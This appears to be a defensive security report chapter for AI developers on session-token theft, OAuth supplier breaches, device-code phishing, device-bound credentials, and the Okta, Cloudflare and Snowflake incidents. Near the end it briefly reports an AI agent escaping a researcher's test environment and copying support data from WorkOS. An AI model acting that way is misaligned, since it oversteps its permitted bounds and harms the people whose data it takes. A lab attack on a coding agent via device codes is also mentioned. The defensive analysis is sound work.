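*52 billion reasons to worry* (Williams, 2026) reports that the security company NordVPN found 52.4 billion stolen cookies in a year of infostealer data. That number greatly overstates the danger, because many cookies only store preferences or track visitors, and others have expired. But cookies appeared 4.6 times as often as all other stolen data combined.

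Infostealers also take logins for AI services. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Warning* (2026) reported that attackers were using stolen browser sessions to get into paid Claude accounts and use up the owners' allowances. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) describes AI session tokens and API keys (long-lived passwords for programs) found in stolen data. Such accounts may contain internal code that an AI developer's staff pasted into them.

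Tokens can also leak without malware. When a website malfunctions, support staff may ask the user for a HAR file, a recording of the browser's traffic that can include live cookies. Attackers stole such files from Okta's support system in 2023. Users should remove the cookies before sending a recording, and log out afterwards in case they missed one.

### Permissions granted to connected applications

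Many applications ask to read a user's email, files or customer records in another service. If the user clicks "allow", that service issues tokens to the application under OAuth, the standard that OpenID Connect extends. The application's supplier stores the tokens, sometimes for months, and a thief who breaks into the supplier's systems can use them without contacting the user.

This happened to customers of Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft. Many had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales and support records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service, from March to June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

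Between 8 and 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and Snowflake tokens. The intruder also used other stolen Drift tokens to open a very small number of Google email accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every Drift token on 20 August.

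Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. By September, only 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them. The true number is probably in between, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and some victims may have stayed silent. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained why it kept the tokens in its cloud environment. The victims' own MFA did not protect them, because the thief never had to log in as one of their employees.

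Trend Micro traces a similar theft in 2026 to an infostealer infection in about February at Context.ai, a small AI company. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites, had signed up for Context.ai's AI office software with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the intruder appears to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace.

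From there, the intruder took over the employee's Google and Vercel accounts and moved into Vercel's internal systems (Vercel, 2026). The intruder then decrypted settings that some customers had not marked as sensitive. Vercel told those customers to replace any keys or passwords in them.

Staff at an AI developer probably try new AI tools more often than most people. An administrator can block every new application until someone has reviewed the permissions it requests. The administrator should also regularly remove unused connections, because their tokens may still work.

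### Device-code phishing

Televisions and some command-line tools have no convenient way to show a login page. They can use the device code flow instead:

1. The device asks the identity provider for a short code and displays it.
2. The user opens the identity provider's real login page on a phone or laptop, enters the code and logs in.
3. The identity provider issues access and refresh tokens to the device that requested the code.

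In device-code phishing, the attacker requests the code and persuades the victim to enter it, and the tokens then go to the attacker. A security key does not prevent this, because the victim is on the genuine page and every FIDO2 check passes. The identity provider cannot verify that the person entering the code owns the device that requested it.

Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had used this method since August 2024 against governments, defence organisations, technology companies and others. The attackers posed as prominent people on messaging apps, then sent invitations to online meetings in which the "meeting ID" was a device code. Once inside an account, they searched its messages for words such as "password", "admin" and "secret", and sent similar invitations to the victim's colleagues.

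In July 2026 Microsoft concluded that Storm-2372 was part of Midnight Blizzard, its name for hackers working for the SVR. The SVR is the Russian agency behind the forged SAML tokens of 2020.

The group had also begun using stolen tokens to register its own device in the victim's Entra ID. Like an added passkey, such a device survives a password reset. The security company Huntress counted 468 such devices at 305 organisations in November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *Device Code Phishing*. The victims' administrators have to find and delete each one.

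Ordinary criminals now use device-code phishing too. ThaiCERT's *Surge in Device Code Phishing Attacks* (2026) reported a 37-fold increase and at least 11 phishing kits by April. According to Heaton's *A real Microsoft page, a real code, and a stranger* (2026), one of these kits, EvilTokens, cost $1,500 plus $500 a month, and criminals used it to enter more than 12,000 inboxes at more than 10,000 organisations in seven months. Seven months' use would have cost about $5,000, half the budget of an OC2 attacker. In September, Microsoft announced in *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) that it and its partners had disrupted the service.

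Microsoft recommends blocking the device code flow wherever possible. This is harder for an AI developer than for most companies, because researchers often work on remote servers that have no browser. AI coding agents can also use the flow. In *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents*, Oren and Edry (2026) extended the attack to one such agent, GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, in a laboratory. An AI developer could block the flow by default and allow it only for accounts that need it, but never for administrators of the identity provider.

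### Shorter lifetimes and fresh logins

The simplest defence against a stolen token is to make it expire sooner. If sessions lasted 12 hours instead of two weeks, users would have to log in once a day, and many stolen cookies would expire before a criminal could sell them. But with ten-minute sessions, a researcher would have to log in 48 times in an eight-hour day, and would soon start approving login prompts without reading them.

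Refresh tokens solve this problem for programs, but a thief can steal the refresh token instead. Some identity providers therefore replace the refresh token each time a program uses it. If someone later presents an old one, two parties probably have copies, so the provider can cancel the whole series. Neither the real user nor the thief can then get new tokens without a new login.

If the server marks the whole session as "recently authenticated" for 60 seconds after the researcher touches the key, a thief with the same cookie could keep trying and get in during that time. It is safer to require a touch for each sensitive action and accept it only for that action.

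### Checking the network and the device

A server can refuse a cookie that arrives from outside the company's network. This works well if the server accepts only the company's own addresses, but looser rules, such as requiring the same country or city, are easy to get around. Storm-2372, for example, connected through proxies (intermediate computers that hide the sender's address) in regions that matched its targets.

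Companies can also require a managed device, meaning a laptop that the company configures and monitors. However, many systems check the device only during login, so a thief who copies the cookie afterwards can use it on any computer. A better design sends every request through a gateway that requires the laptop to prove its identity with a private key. Malware can copy a key stored in an ordinary file, so the key should be in the laptop's security chip.

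### Access tokens that need a key

Proof-of-possession tokens apply the same idea to the token itself. The identity provider puts a fingerprint of the user's public key inside the token, and the service accepts the token only from someone who can use the matching private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has published two ways to do this.

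With mutual TLS (2020), the program proves it has the private key while setting up its encrypted connection. The service then checks that the connection's certificate matches the fingerprint in the token. This suits programs that connect to each other inside a data centre, but it is awkward for browsers, which may ask the user to choose a certificate, and for companies whose network equipment ends the encrypted connection before it reaches the service.

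DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession (2023), puts the proof in each request. In simplified form:

proof = Sign(private key, method ‖ address ‖ time ‖ unique ID ‖ SHA-256(access token))

The method is the type of request, such as reading or writing. A thief who intercepts the proof cannot use it at another address, with another token, or after a short time. The service can also record each proof's ID and reject repeats. DPoP needs no certificates and works through ordinary network equipment, but if the program keeps the key in a file, an infostealer can take both the key and the token.

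Both the identity provider and the service have to support these methods. Okta can issue DPoP tokens, and Keycloak, free identity provider software, supports both DPoP and mutual TLS. Microsoft's Entra ID has its own version, token protection, which as of 2025 covered mainly desktop applications and not browser sessions. Vercel said in November 2026 that it was working on DPoP for its command-line tool (Zorz, 2026, *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*).

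### Device Bound Session Credentials

Websites rely on cookies, and few of them could easily switch to signing every request. Google's answer is Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which requires a signature only when the browser renews a cookie. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*, explains the process:

1. The user logs in as usual, and the site's reply tells the browser to register a key.
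2. The browser creates a key pair in the computer's security chip and sends the public key to the site. The private key cannot leave the chip.
3. The site stores the public key and issues a cookie that lasts only a few minutes.
4. When the cookie is about to expire, the browser contacts the site's renewal address. The site can send a challenge, which the browser must sign with the private key.
5. If the signature is correct, the site issues a new cookie. If not, it can refuse.

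The user sees none of this. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can use it until it expires but cannot renew it.

Corbado, which sells passkey software, checked browser support on 3 October 2026. Corbado found the following:

| Browser | Windows | macOS | Linux and phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Yes | Rolling out | No |
| Edge | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safari | Not available | No | No |
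| Firefox | No | No | No |

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposes the standard. Support in Edge is less certain than it appears in the table, because Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, said a month later that only Chrome on Mac and Windows supported DBSC. Chrome on a Mac may not have it enabled, either. In *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*, Helme found that Google had put his Mac in a comparison group with the feature switched off. The lack of Linux support is a serious gap for an AI developer whose researchers use Linux.

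The website has to support DBSC too. Google turned it on by default for all its accounts in Chrome on Windows in May 2026, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Okta took part in trials and Microsoft helped design the standard, but this doesn't mean their customers' sessions are bound today. Balliauw's *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (2026) describes an experimental version that developers can try with Microsoft's .NET 11.

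With single sign-on, binding the identity provider's cookie does not bind the separate cookies that applications issue after the login. Google is still developing a way to tie an application's session to the key the identity provider used. Until that is available, each application has to add DBSC itself.

Helme did this for Report URI, a website-security service, in just under four months. Three weeks after the service began offering DBSC at every login, 67.7 per cent of active sessions used it. Most of Report URI's users are developers and security professionals, so the share may differ on other sites.

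The remaining third had ordinary cookies, because DBSC lets unsupported browsers continue as before. This fallback is sensible for a public website, but it leaves the same kind of gap as allowing a weaker login method. A developer should refuse unbound sessions on any site that gives access to the weights or allows changes to login settings.

### A 12-hour cookie and a five-minute one

Suppose a thief copies a researcher's cookie at a random moment and uses it from another computer. The figures below compare an ordinary 12-hour cookie with a device-bound cookie that the browser renews every five minutes. They assume the thief can download 100 megabytes per second.

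| | Ordinary 12-hour cookie | Device-bound five-minute cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Average time left when stolen | 6 hours | 2.5 minutes |
| Longest possible time left | 12 hours | 5 minutes |
| Most data the thief could copy | About 4.3 terabytes | 30 gigabytes |
| Chance that it still works two hours later | 83% | 0% |

A thief with the ordinary cookie could copy a one-terabyte model in under three hours. The bound cookie would usually expire before anyone could sell it, and even a thief who used it immediately could take only 3 per cent of the model. The server must also stop downloads when the cookie expires, because a long download could continue past the deadline if the server checks the cookie only at the start.

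Even in five minutes, a thief could create a new API key or approve a connected application, either of which might last for months. Both actions should therefore require a new security-key signature, as adding a login method should.

Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in session theft where Google used DBSC, but give no figure. Theft of Google sessions has not stopped. In September, four months after Google turned DBSC on by default, The Hacker News' *JSCeal Malware Can Bypass Google Authentication Using Stolen Session Cookies* (2026) described malware that can replay Google sessions. Theft may continue partly because some browsers don't support DBSC.

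### What binding does not stop

Malware on the researcher's computer can send requests through the researcher's browser without copying the cookie to another machine. The browser renews the cookie as usual because the security chip is present. The requests come from the right device, on the right network, with a valid session. DPoP and mutual TLS have the same weakness if the malware can use the chip to sign.

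Binding still forces the attacker to work while the computer is on, and gives the company's monitoring software more time to notice the malware. Requiring a touch on a security key for each sensitive action also helps, though malware could wait until the researcher expects to touch the key. A separate computer used only for work on the weights, with no email or general web browsing, would be less likely to get infected.

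DBSC does not stop relay phishing either. In a relay, the attacker's computer logs in to the real site, so the site would bind the session to the attacker's chip. *DBSC/DPOP as Complementary Technologies to FIDO Authentication* (Weeden and Ho, 2025) rightly presents device binding as an addition to phishing-resistant login, not a substitute. DBSC also would not have protected the Drift customers, whose stolen tokens were on a supplier's servers, not in a browser.

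### Why "log out everywhere" may not work

A user who suspects a theft can often click "log out everywhere". At an identity provider, this usually ends the central session and cancels the refresh tokens the provider issued. It may leave several other things working:

- **Application sessions.** These can outlast the central session, as they can after an administrator disables an account.
- **Access tokens.** Many services check only the signature and expiry time, so a stolen token may work for the rest of its hour.
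- **Connected applications.** A supplier such as Drift has its own tokens, which logging out in a browser may not cancel.
- **Devices and login methods the attacker added.** These can start new sessions.

Shared-signal standards address the first two problems. The OpenID Foundation approved final versions of its Shared Signals Framework and Continuous Access Evaluation Profile in September 2025. An application subscribes to security messages from the identity provider. When an administrator ends a session, the identity provider sends a signed message naming the user or session, and the application can end its own session at once. Other messages report a changed login method or a laptop that no longer meets the company's rules. Applications can send messages too, so one that detects a stolen cookie could warn the identity provider.

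Microsoft built an earlier system of this kind, continuous access evaluation, for its own services, including Exchange email and SharePoint files. It can take up to 15 minutes to act on some events. That is much better than waiting hours for a session to expire, but a thief copying 100 megabytes per second could still take 90 gigabytes in 15 minutes.

The standards help only with applications that support them, and those applications can respond differently to the same message. A developer should test this before an emergency by ending a test user's sessions and timing how long each application, command-line tool and storage connection keeps working. For the system that holds the weights, the developer could avoid the delay by having the storage service check every request against a live list of cancelled sessions.

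After a theft, the security team should cancel the account's tokens in each application and remove anything the attacker added. It also has to replace any passwords or keys that the stolen session gave access to. In the Drift case, the thief was looking for such passwords and keys, and cancelling the Drift tokens did not make them safe.

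## The Okta compromises of 2022 and 2023

Okta had more than 18,000 customers in 2023. Intruders twice reached some of them through its support operation, without breaking into the service that handles logins. In 2022 they took control of a contractor's computer. In 2023 they used a stolen password to read files that customers had sent to the support desk, and some of those files contained live session tokens.

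### A contractor's computer in January 2022

Okta hired some of its support engineers through Sitel, an outsourcing company. Late on 20 January 2022, Okta's security team received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the MFA prompt that followed, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert, according to the timeline Okta (2022) published in March. Okta then passed its evidence to Sitel, which hired a forensic firm.

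Lapsus$, a group that tricked employees and extorted companies, had remote control of the engineer's computer, which was already logged in to Okta's support tools. Okta, however, thought it had stopped a break-in. Sitel's investigators finished in late February, and on 17 March Okta received a summary that left out the intruder's screenshots. The public and most of Okta's customers learned of the breach when Lapsus$ posted the screenshots online on 22 March.

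The screenshots showed SuperUser, the tool support engineers use to help with customers' accounts. Lapsus$ claimed it could have reset the password and MFA of about 95 per cent of Okta's clients. Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) explains that an engineer can start a reset but cannot choose or see the new password, so an attacker would also need the user's email account.

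Okta first said the intrusion might have affected up to 366 customers, about 2.5 per cent of the total. It had counted every customer whose account any Sitel employee opened in SuperUser between 16 and 21 January, when the intruder had access to Sitel's network, although nearly all of that activity was ordinary support work. A forensic firm hired by Okta later narrowed the estimate to two customers. In its closing report, Okta (2022) said the intruder had controlled one computer for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January and had opened those two customers' accounts. The intruder also saw some information in Slack and Jira, a task tracker, but did not manage to reset a password, change any settings or log in to an Okta account directly.

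The figure of 366 was an upper limit that Okta worked out in about a day from more than 125,000 log entries. Okta could probably have produced the smaller figure much sooner if it had managed the contractor's computer itself. It now manages the computers that outside companies use to access its support tools.

Cloudflare learned of the intrusion from a tweet containing screenshots, one of which showed a Cloudflare employee's email address beside a window that offered a password reset. Cloudflare suspended that account and searched its own copy of Okta's logs, which it collected every five minutes and kept for longer than Okta's 90 days (Cloudflare, 2022). An intruder inside Okta could not have altered the entries Cloudflare already held. Cloudflare then reset the passwords of all 144 employees who had changed a password or second factor since 1 December, and required each of them to prove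 their identity on a video call. Okta confirmed that it saw nothing suspicious more than four hours after the tweet.

The intruder never completed a reset at any customer, and so probably never got far enough to need a hardware key, although Cloudflare later wrote that its keys had "stopped this attack". Cloudflare's keys would have been a serious obstacle, because an attacker would have had to replace the employee's key as well as the password.

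Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable and an Okta customer, wrote that "two months is too long", CRN reported in *‘Two Months Is Too Long’*. He also complained that Okta had given customers no technical details for checking their own systems. In a statement quoted by The Record, Okta conceded "that we made a mistake" and said it should have pressed Sitel harder for information. It ended its contract with Sitel and reduced what support engineers can see.

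### A saved password in 2023

The next intrusion came through an Okta employee who had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop. A service account's username and password were saved in that Google account. Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, says the thief most likely got them by compromising the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices.

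The service account could view and update customers' support cases. It could not use MFA as a person would, but Goodin, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2023), argued that Okta should have regularly changed the account's credentials and limited which network addresses could connect to it.

Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, the intruder opened files belonging to 134 Okta customers. Some were HAR files, which record browser activity and can include live cookies. The intruder used session tokens from these files to take over sessions at five customers. Three of the five have described what happened: Cloudflare, the password-manager company 1Password, and BeyondTrust, which sells software for controlling privileged accounts.

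| Date | Customers | Okta |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 1Password reports suspicious activity | Suspects malware or phishing at 1Password |
| 2 October | BeyondTrust reports an attack on an administrator's account | Does not believe that its own systems are the cause |
| 3 October | BeyondTrust asks the support desk to involve Okta's security team | Reports no known breach |
| 11 October | BeyondTrust explains on a video call why it suspects Okta | Agrees to supply more logs |
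| 12 October | A third customer reports suspicious activity | Continues investigating |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust supplies a network address the attacker used | Begins searching for it |
| 16 October | | Finds the service account |
| 17 October | | Disables the account and cancels the tokens it knows the intruder took |
| 18 October | Cloudflare detects an intruder | Discovers that its logs lack the intruder's final hours |
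| 19 October | | Cancels the remaining tokens and confirms the breach to customers |

BeyondTrust therefore waited 17 days for confirmation, and the intruder kept access to the support system for 18 days after 1Password's first report.

Much of the delay came from how the support system logged file access. Opening a file from within a support case produced one type of event, but the intruder used a general "Files" page, which produced another. Okta's investigators looked only at the first type for 14 days, until they used the IP address from BeyondTrust to find events of the second type.

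The same gap misled 1Password. Okta's logs seemed to show that nobody had opened the company's HAR file before the attack, so its investigators suspected malware on their own employee's laptop, but they scanned it and found nothing. 1Password could not confirm the real cause until 20 October (Canahuati, 2023, *Okta Support System incident and 1Password*).

Okta shut the intruder out of its support system on 17 October, but it had not yet discovered the last downloads, so it left the tokens in those files working. The next day, the intruder entered Cloudflare's Okta account with a stolen token, probably one of these.

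### How the customers noticed

A member of 1Password's IT team received an email about a list of the company's Okta administrators that they had not requested. 1Password's *Security Incident report [Internal Report]* (2023) explains that an intruder had taken over the employee's session and had changed and activated a connection to a Google identity provider. This could have let the intruder log in as other employees, much as attackers did that summer after the administrator resets by telephone.

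1Password removed the Google connection over the weekend, shortened administrators' sessions and reduced the number of super administrators. When the intruder came back on 2 October to use it, the login failed. The company was partly lucky that the request for the report triggered the email. It has since added automatic alerts.

BeyondTrust (2023) gives the most detailed account of the controls that worked. On 2 October, one of the company's Okta administrators uploaded a HAR file at Okta support's request. Within 30 minutes, someone was using the file's session cookie from a Malaysian IP address linked to anonymizing services. The administrator had logged in with FIDO2, which does not stop someone from reusing a copied cookie.

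The intruder first tried the administrator console but failed, because BeyondTrust allowed access only from company-managed devices running Okta's authentication app. The main Okta dashboard required MFA again, which the intruder could not supply. But Okta's API accepted the cookie without those checks, and the intruder used it to create an account called "svc_network_backup", a name chosen to resemble BeyondTrust's real service accounts.

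BeyondTrust's monitoring software detected activity from the Malaysian address with no matching login, among other signs, and its security team disabled the new account before anyone used it. The security key also let the team quickly rule out relay phishing and look for another source, which turned out to be the HAR file. BeyondTrust sells the monitoring software, but its description of the gap in the programming interface is useful whatever product a company buys.

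Cloudflare detected the attack on 18 October, more than 24 hours before Okta told it about the breach. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruder had compromised two employees' accounts and used a session with administrator privileges. Cloudflare's security team contained the intrusion before it reached customer data or the production network.

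### The list of support users

On 29 November, Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded a report listing the names and email addresses of all users of its customer support system. The report covered nearly all of Okta's customers. The exceptions were some government customers and customers of its Auth0 product, who used separate support systems. The intruder had run the report on 28 September, the first day of the intrusion.

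*October Customer Support Security Incident* (Bradbury, 2023) describes how investigators initially underestimated how much data the intruder's report contained. They had recreated the report to check its contents but left its filters on. They later noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs, and when they removed the filters, the sizes roughly matched.

For 99.6 per cent of users, the only contact details were a name and an email address. The list is still useful for phishing, because many users of the support system administer their company's logins. At the time, 6 per cent of Okta's customers did not require MFA for administrators.

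### Four credentials at Cloudflare

Cloudflare meant to replace every credential exposed through the Okta breach, but it missed one access token and three service accounts, out of thousands, because staff wrongly believed nobody used them. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas describe the aftermath in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*.

On 14 November, almost four weeks after the first intrusion, an attacker began testing where the credentials worked. The credentials did not work on Cloudflare's Okta login. The next day, the attacker used the token to get through Cloudflare's gateway and used one of the service accounts to enter its internal wiki and bug tracker. That account belonged to Smartsheet, a planning application, and had administrator rights over the bug tracker.

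The attacker searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token", and read tickets about bypassing MFA and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. They also created an ordinary-looking user account, in case Cloudflare disabled the first one. On 22 November they installed remote-control software on the server that ran the bug tracker. They then viewed 120 of Cloudflare's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 of them to that server. Cloudflare could not confirm that the code had left its network but assumed that it had.

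At 15:58 on 23 November, the attacker added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. An automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later. The team disabled the account at 16:35 and found the attacker's own user account at 17:23. The attacker's last known activity was the following morning.

Cloudflare found no evidence that the attacker had reached its global network, customer databases or AI models. It credits its access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys with limiting the attacker's access. The security company CrowdStrike investigated separately and found no activity that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare believes the attacker worked for a state.

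As a precaution, Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and rebuilt every machine in its global network. It also returned equipment from an unopened data centre in Brazil to the manufacturers for inspection. The manufacturers found nothing, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway. Many of its technical staff worked on this emergency response until 5 January.

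Okta pointed out that it had told customers on 19 October to replace their credentials, according to CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*. That is a fair reply, and Cloudflare accepted the blame for the four credentials it had failed to replace.

### Criticism of Okta and what it changed

Okta's handling of the first reports is harder to defend. Charlotte Wylie, its deputy chief information security officer, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that the company initially believed BeyondTrust's alert did not result from a breach of Okta's own systems. That belief may have been reasonable on 2 October, since most stolen sessions come from the customer's side, but it was much less so by 12 October, when three customers had reported suspicious activity. Zaman and colleagues urged Okta to act immediately on any report of a compromise, tell customers promptly and require hardware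 keys for all systems, including those of outside support companies.

Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, admitted that "we're short of where we need to be", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The company paused work on new products for 90 days to focus on security. It blocked personal Google profiles on work laptops and added monitoring to the support system. By February 2024, employees could no longer use personal phones for work, according to Axios' *Okta introduces new security plan after October cyberattack* (2024).

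Okta also gave customers more control over their administrators' access. According to its closing notice, customers can end a session when its network address changes, require a new MFA check for high-impact actions, and limit API access to listed addresses. They can also grant administrators privileges only for as long as they are needed. Stroz Friedberg, a forensic firm Okta hired to investigate independently, found no further malicious activity.

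Some evidence suggests that the changes worked. In August 2025, the thief who took Drift customers' tokens tried to use one to access Okta's own Salesforce account. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident*, the attempt failed because it came from an IP address Okta had not approved. Goodin said the 2023 service account should have had this kind of control. Bradbury also described the blocked attempts to CyberScoop, which noted that many companies do not set such limits because the work is manual and needs information from every supplier.

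### What an AI developer should do differently

A developer that uses an outside identity provider should find out what the provider's support staff can do to the developer's accounts. If they can start password or MFA resets, each one should trigger an alert, and a reset for anyone with access to weights should suspend that access until the developer has confirmed the reset with that person. Okta's engineers can enter a customer's account through a feature called "impersonation", but only if the customer's administrator grants permission. The developer should grant it for one support case at a time and withdraw it afterwards.

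The developer should also ask the supplier who employs its support staff, who manages their computers, and how to reach its security team directly. BeyondTrust lost time because its warning first went to ordinary support staff. Keeping a separate copy of the supplier's logs, as Cloudflare did, lets a developer start investigating before the supplier responds.

Support records are sensitive even if they contain no tokens. In October 2026, an AI agent escaped from a security researcher's test environment and copied data from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, another identity supplier. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says that anyone on the internet could reach the tool's programming interface, which accepted a predictable credential. WorkOS did not notice for five days. The agent took contact details and excerpts from support conversations, but there was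 no evidence that it had reached the login service. The researcher said they had deleted the data. A criminal with the same records could phone a developer's administrator and mention a real problem the administrator had recently reported.

Alerts should cover new administrators, new connections to outside identity providers, accounts created through the API, and sessions with no matching login. The security team needs to compare each new account with an approved request, because a malicious account can have a plausible name such as "svc_network_backup".

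For accounts that can reach the weights, an alert alone may not stop a theft in time. Cloudflare disabled the Smartsheet account 37 minutes after the attacker made it an administrator, a good response time for a public holiday. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy about 222 gigabytes in that time. A developer could automatically block any new administrator from the weights until a second person approves the change.

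Before sending a HAR file, staff should remove the cookies with a cleaning tool, log out, and check that the old session no longer works. Logging out at the end of the day would have been too late at BeyondTrust, where the attacker began within 30 minutes of the upload. Where possible, staff should record the problem with a test account that has no administrator rights. Cloudflare released a free cleaning tool after the breach (Tomé and Zaman, 2023, *Okta compromise (and HAR sanitizer for all) special edition*), and BTW Media reports that Chrome now offers a cleaned export. The developer should also delete old recordings from its own wiki and ticket system, as Cloudflare did in November.

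After a breach at the supplier, the developer should replace every credential that the intruder might have seen, including those that seem unused. This requires a list, made beforehand, of each credential's owner, what it opens and when a program last used it. Staff should disable any credential they think is unused. If something then stops working, the credential was in use, and they can issue a new one. Cloudflare had 27 days to take these steps before the attacker returned.

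## The 2024 Snowflake customer breaches

Snowflake runs a cloud service where companies store and analyse large datasets. In 2024 a small group of criminals used stolen passwords to log in to the accounts of about 165 customers, copy their data and demand money. The victims kept valuable files in the cloud behind a login, as many AI developers do with model weights.

### How the thieves got in

According to Krebs on Security, criminals learned at the end of 2023 that many large companies had uploaded sensitive customer data to Snowflake accounts that required only a username and password. They searched criminal markets for Snowflake logins, then began using them. Mandiant, which investigated the thefts and calls the group UNC5537, published its findings on 10 June 2024. TechTarget reported that Mandiant dated the first activity to 14 April, but American prosecutors later said the conspiracy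 began in February.

Infostealer malware stole the passwords from computers that did not belong to Snowflake, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*. Some of these computers belonged to contractors, who also used them for personal activities. A contractor may have several clients, so one infected laptop can expose logins to several companies, none of which monitors the laptop.

Many of the stolen passwords were old. Pernet (2024), in *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion*, reports that infostealers had taken some as early as November 2020, about 41 months before the first activity Mandiant found. Credentials had already leaked for 79.7 per cent of the accounts the group used. Credentials for the rest may have leaked too, because criminals also trade logins privately, where researchers can't see them.

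For customers that hired it to investigate, Mandiant traced the intrusion to exposed credentials. It did not study every victim that closely, but court documents from 2026 describe the same method for the whole campaign. Mandiant found no evidence that the thieves got in by breaching Snowflake's own corporate systems.

### Three missing controls

According to SecurityWeek's summary of Mandiant's findings, the compromised accounts all lacked MFA and a network allow-list (a list of the internet addresses allowed to connect), and their owners had not replaced passwords exposed long before.

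MFA would probably have helped most, even by text message, because the group was using a collection of old passwords. Some customers may have had MFA at their identity provider, but a local Snowflake password bypasses it.

Changing passwords regularly would have stopped only some of the attackers' logins. If a customer had changed its passwords every 90 days, one stolen in November 2020 would have stopped working by about February 2021, but one stolen a week before the attack would still have worked. Customers could also have searched leaked data for their own credentials, which in principle could have warned them about up to four-fifths of the accounts the attackers used.

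### How a network allow-list works

When someone connects, the service checks their internet address against the list and refuses any address that isn't on it, even if the password is correct. A thief can't get in just by faking an address, because the service's replies would go to the real owner of that address and the login could not continue.

IPv4, the older and still common form of internet address, allows about 4.3 billion addresses. A company that allows connections only from a block of 256 accepts about one address in 17 million. Someone who has bought a password can use it only after getting into the company's network or VPN, or finding an infected computer that is already connected.

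Allow-lists also protect software accounts, which cannot answer an MFA prompt. In 2025 an allow-list at Okta blocked the thief who had stolen Drift customers' tokens.

An allow-list is a good second barrier but a poor substitute for MFA. Staff who work from home have to connect through a VPN, so a thief who also has their VPN login can get past the list. Some companies allow all of a cloud provider's addresses because their own software runs there, so an attacker can get past the list by renting a server from the same provider. Malware on an employee's computer connects from an address the company already allows. Someone also has to update the list as offices close and suppliers change.

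### What the victims lost

Kapko (2026) reports in *Army soldier sentenced for spree of attacks on AT&T, Snowflake* that the thieves took six months of call and text records for "nearly all" of AT&T's customers. The records covered more than 100 million people and showed who had contacted whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

AT&T paid a $370,000 ransom in Bitcoin, according to *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (Krebs, 2026). After police arrested one member of the group, another published what he claimed were the call logs of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. He also tried several times to extort $500,000 from AT&T. A developer that paid for the return of stolen weights likewise could not verify that the thief had deleted every copy.

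The number of Ticketmaster customers affected is less certain. A Russian news report, Antipov's *26-летнему хакеру грозит до 32 лет тюрьмы за один из крупнейших взломов* (2026), gives about 560 million. American prosecutors count at least 100 million people across all the victim organizations, which is consistent with the larger figure but doesn't confirm it. Other victims included the bank Santander and the retailers Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus.

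The group collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms, and the victim companies lost over $9.5 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*. It downloaded terabytes of data, about the size of the largest models, so the size of a weights file alone would not have stopped it.

### Where the prosecutions stand

Canadian police arrested Connor Moucka, a software engineer from Ontario, on 30 October 2024. Canada extradited him in July 2025, and on 5 August 2026 he pleaded guilty to computer fraud, wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy. The court scheduled his sentencing for 27 October 2026. He faced at least two years in prison for the identity theft and up to 30 for the other counts.

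Cameron Wagenius, who published the alleged call logs, was an American soldier at the time. On 25 September 2026 a federal court sentenced him to 70 months in prison and ordered him to pay victims $294,978, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026).

Prosecutors indicted John Binns, an American living in Turkey, together with Moucka in October 2024, but Binns is not in US custody. *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (Krebs, 2026) cites sources who said Binns had left a Turkish prison and become a Turkish citizen, which would prevent Turkey from extraditing him.

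Wagenius made only about $1,500 from selling stolen data, but he also tried to sell some to a foreign intelligence service. In RAND's scheme, the group probably belonged between OC2 and OC3, since it was small and relied largely on passwords that other criminals had stolen. The attempted sale should worry an AI developer, because thieves at that level could sell a model's weights to a government even if they had no use for the weights themselves.

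### MFA by choice or by default

Snowflake pointed to its customers' settings, as MFA was available but the affected customers had not required it. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* similarly described the victims as organisations that had not given proper attention to securing their credentials. Customers also choose who gets an account, and Snowflake cannot check a contractor's laptop for malware.

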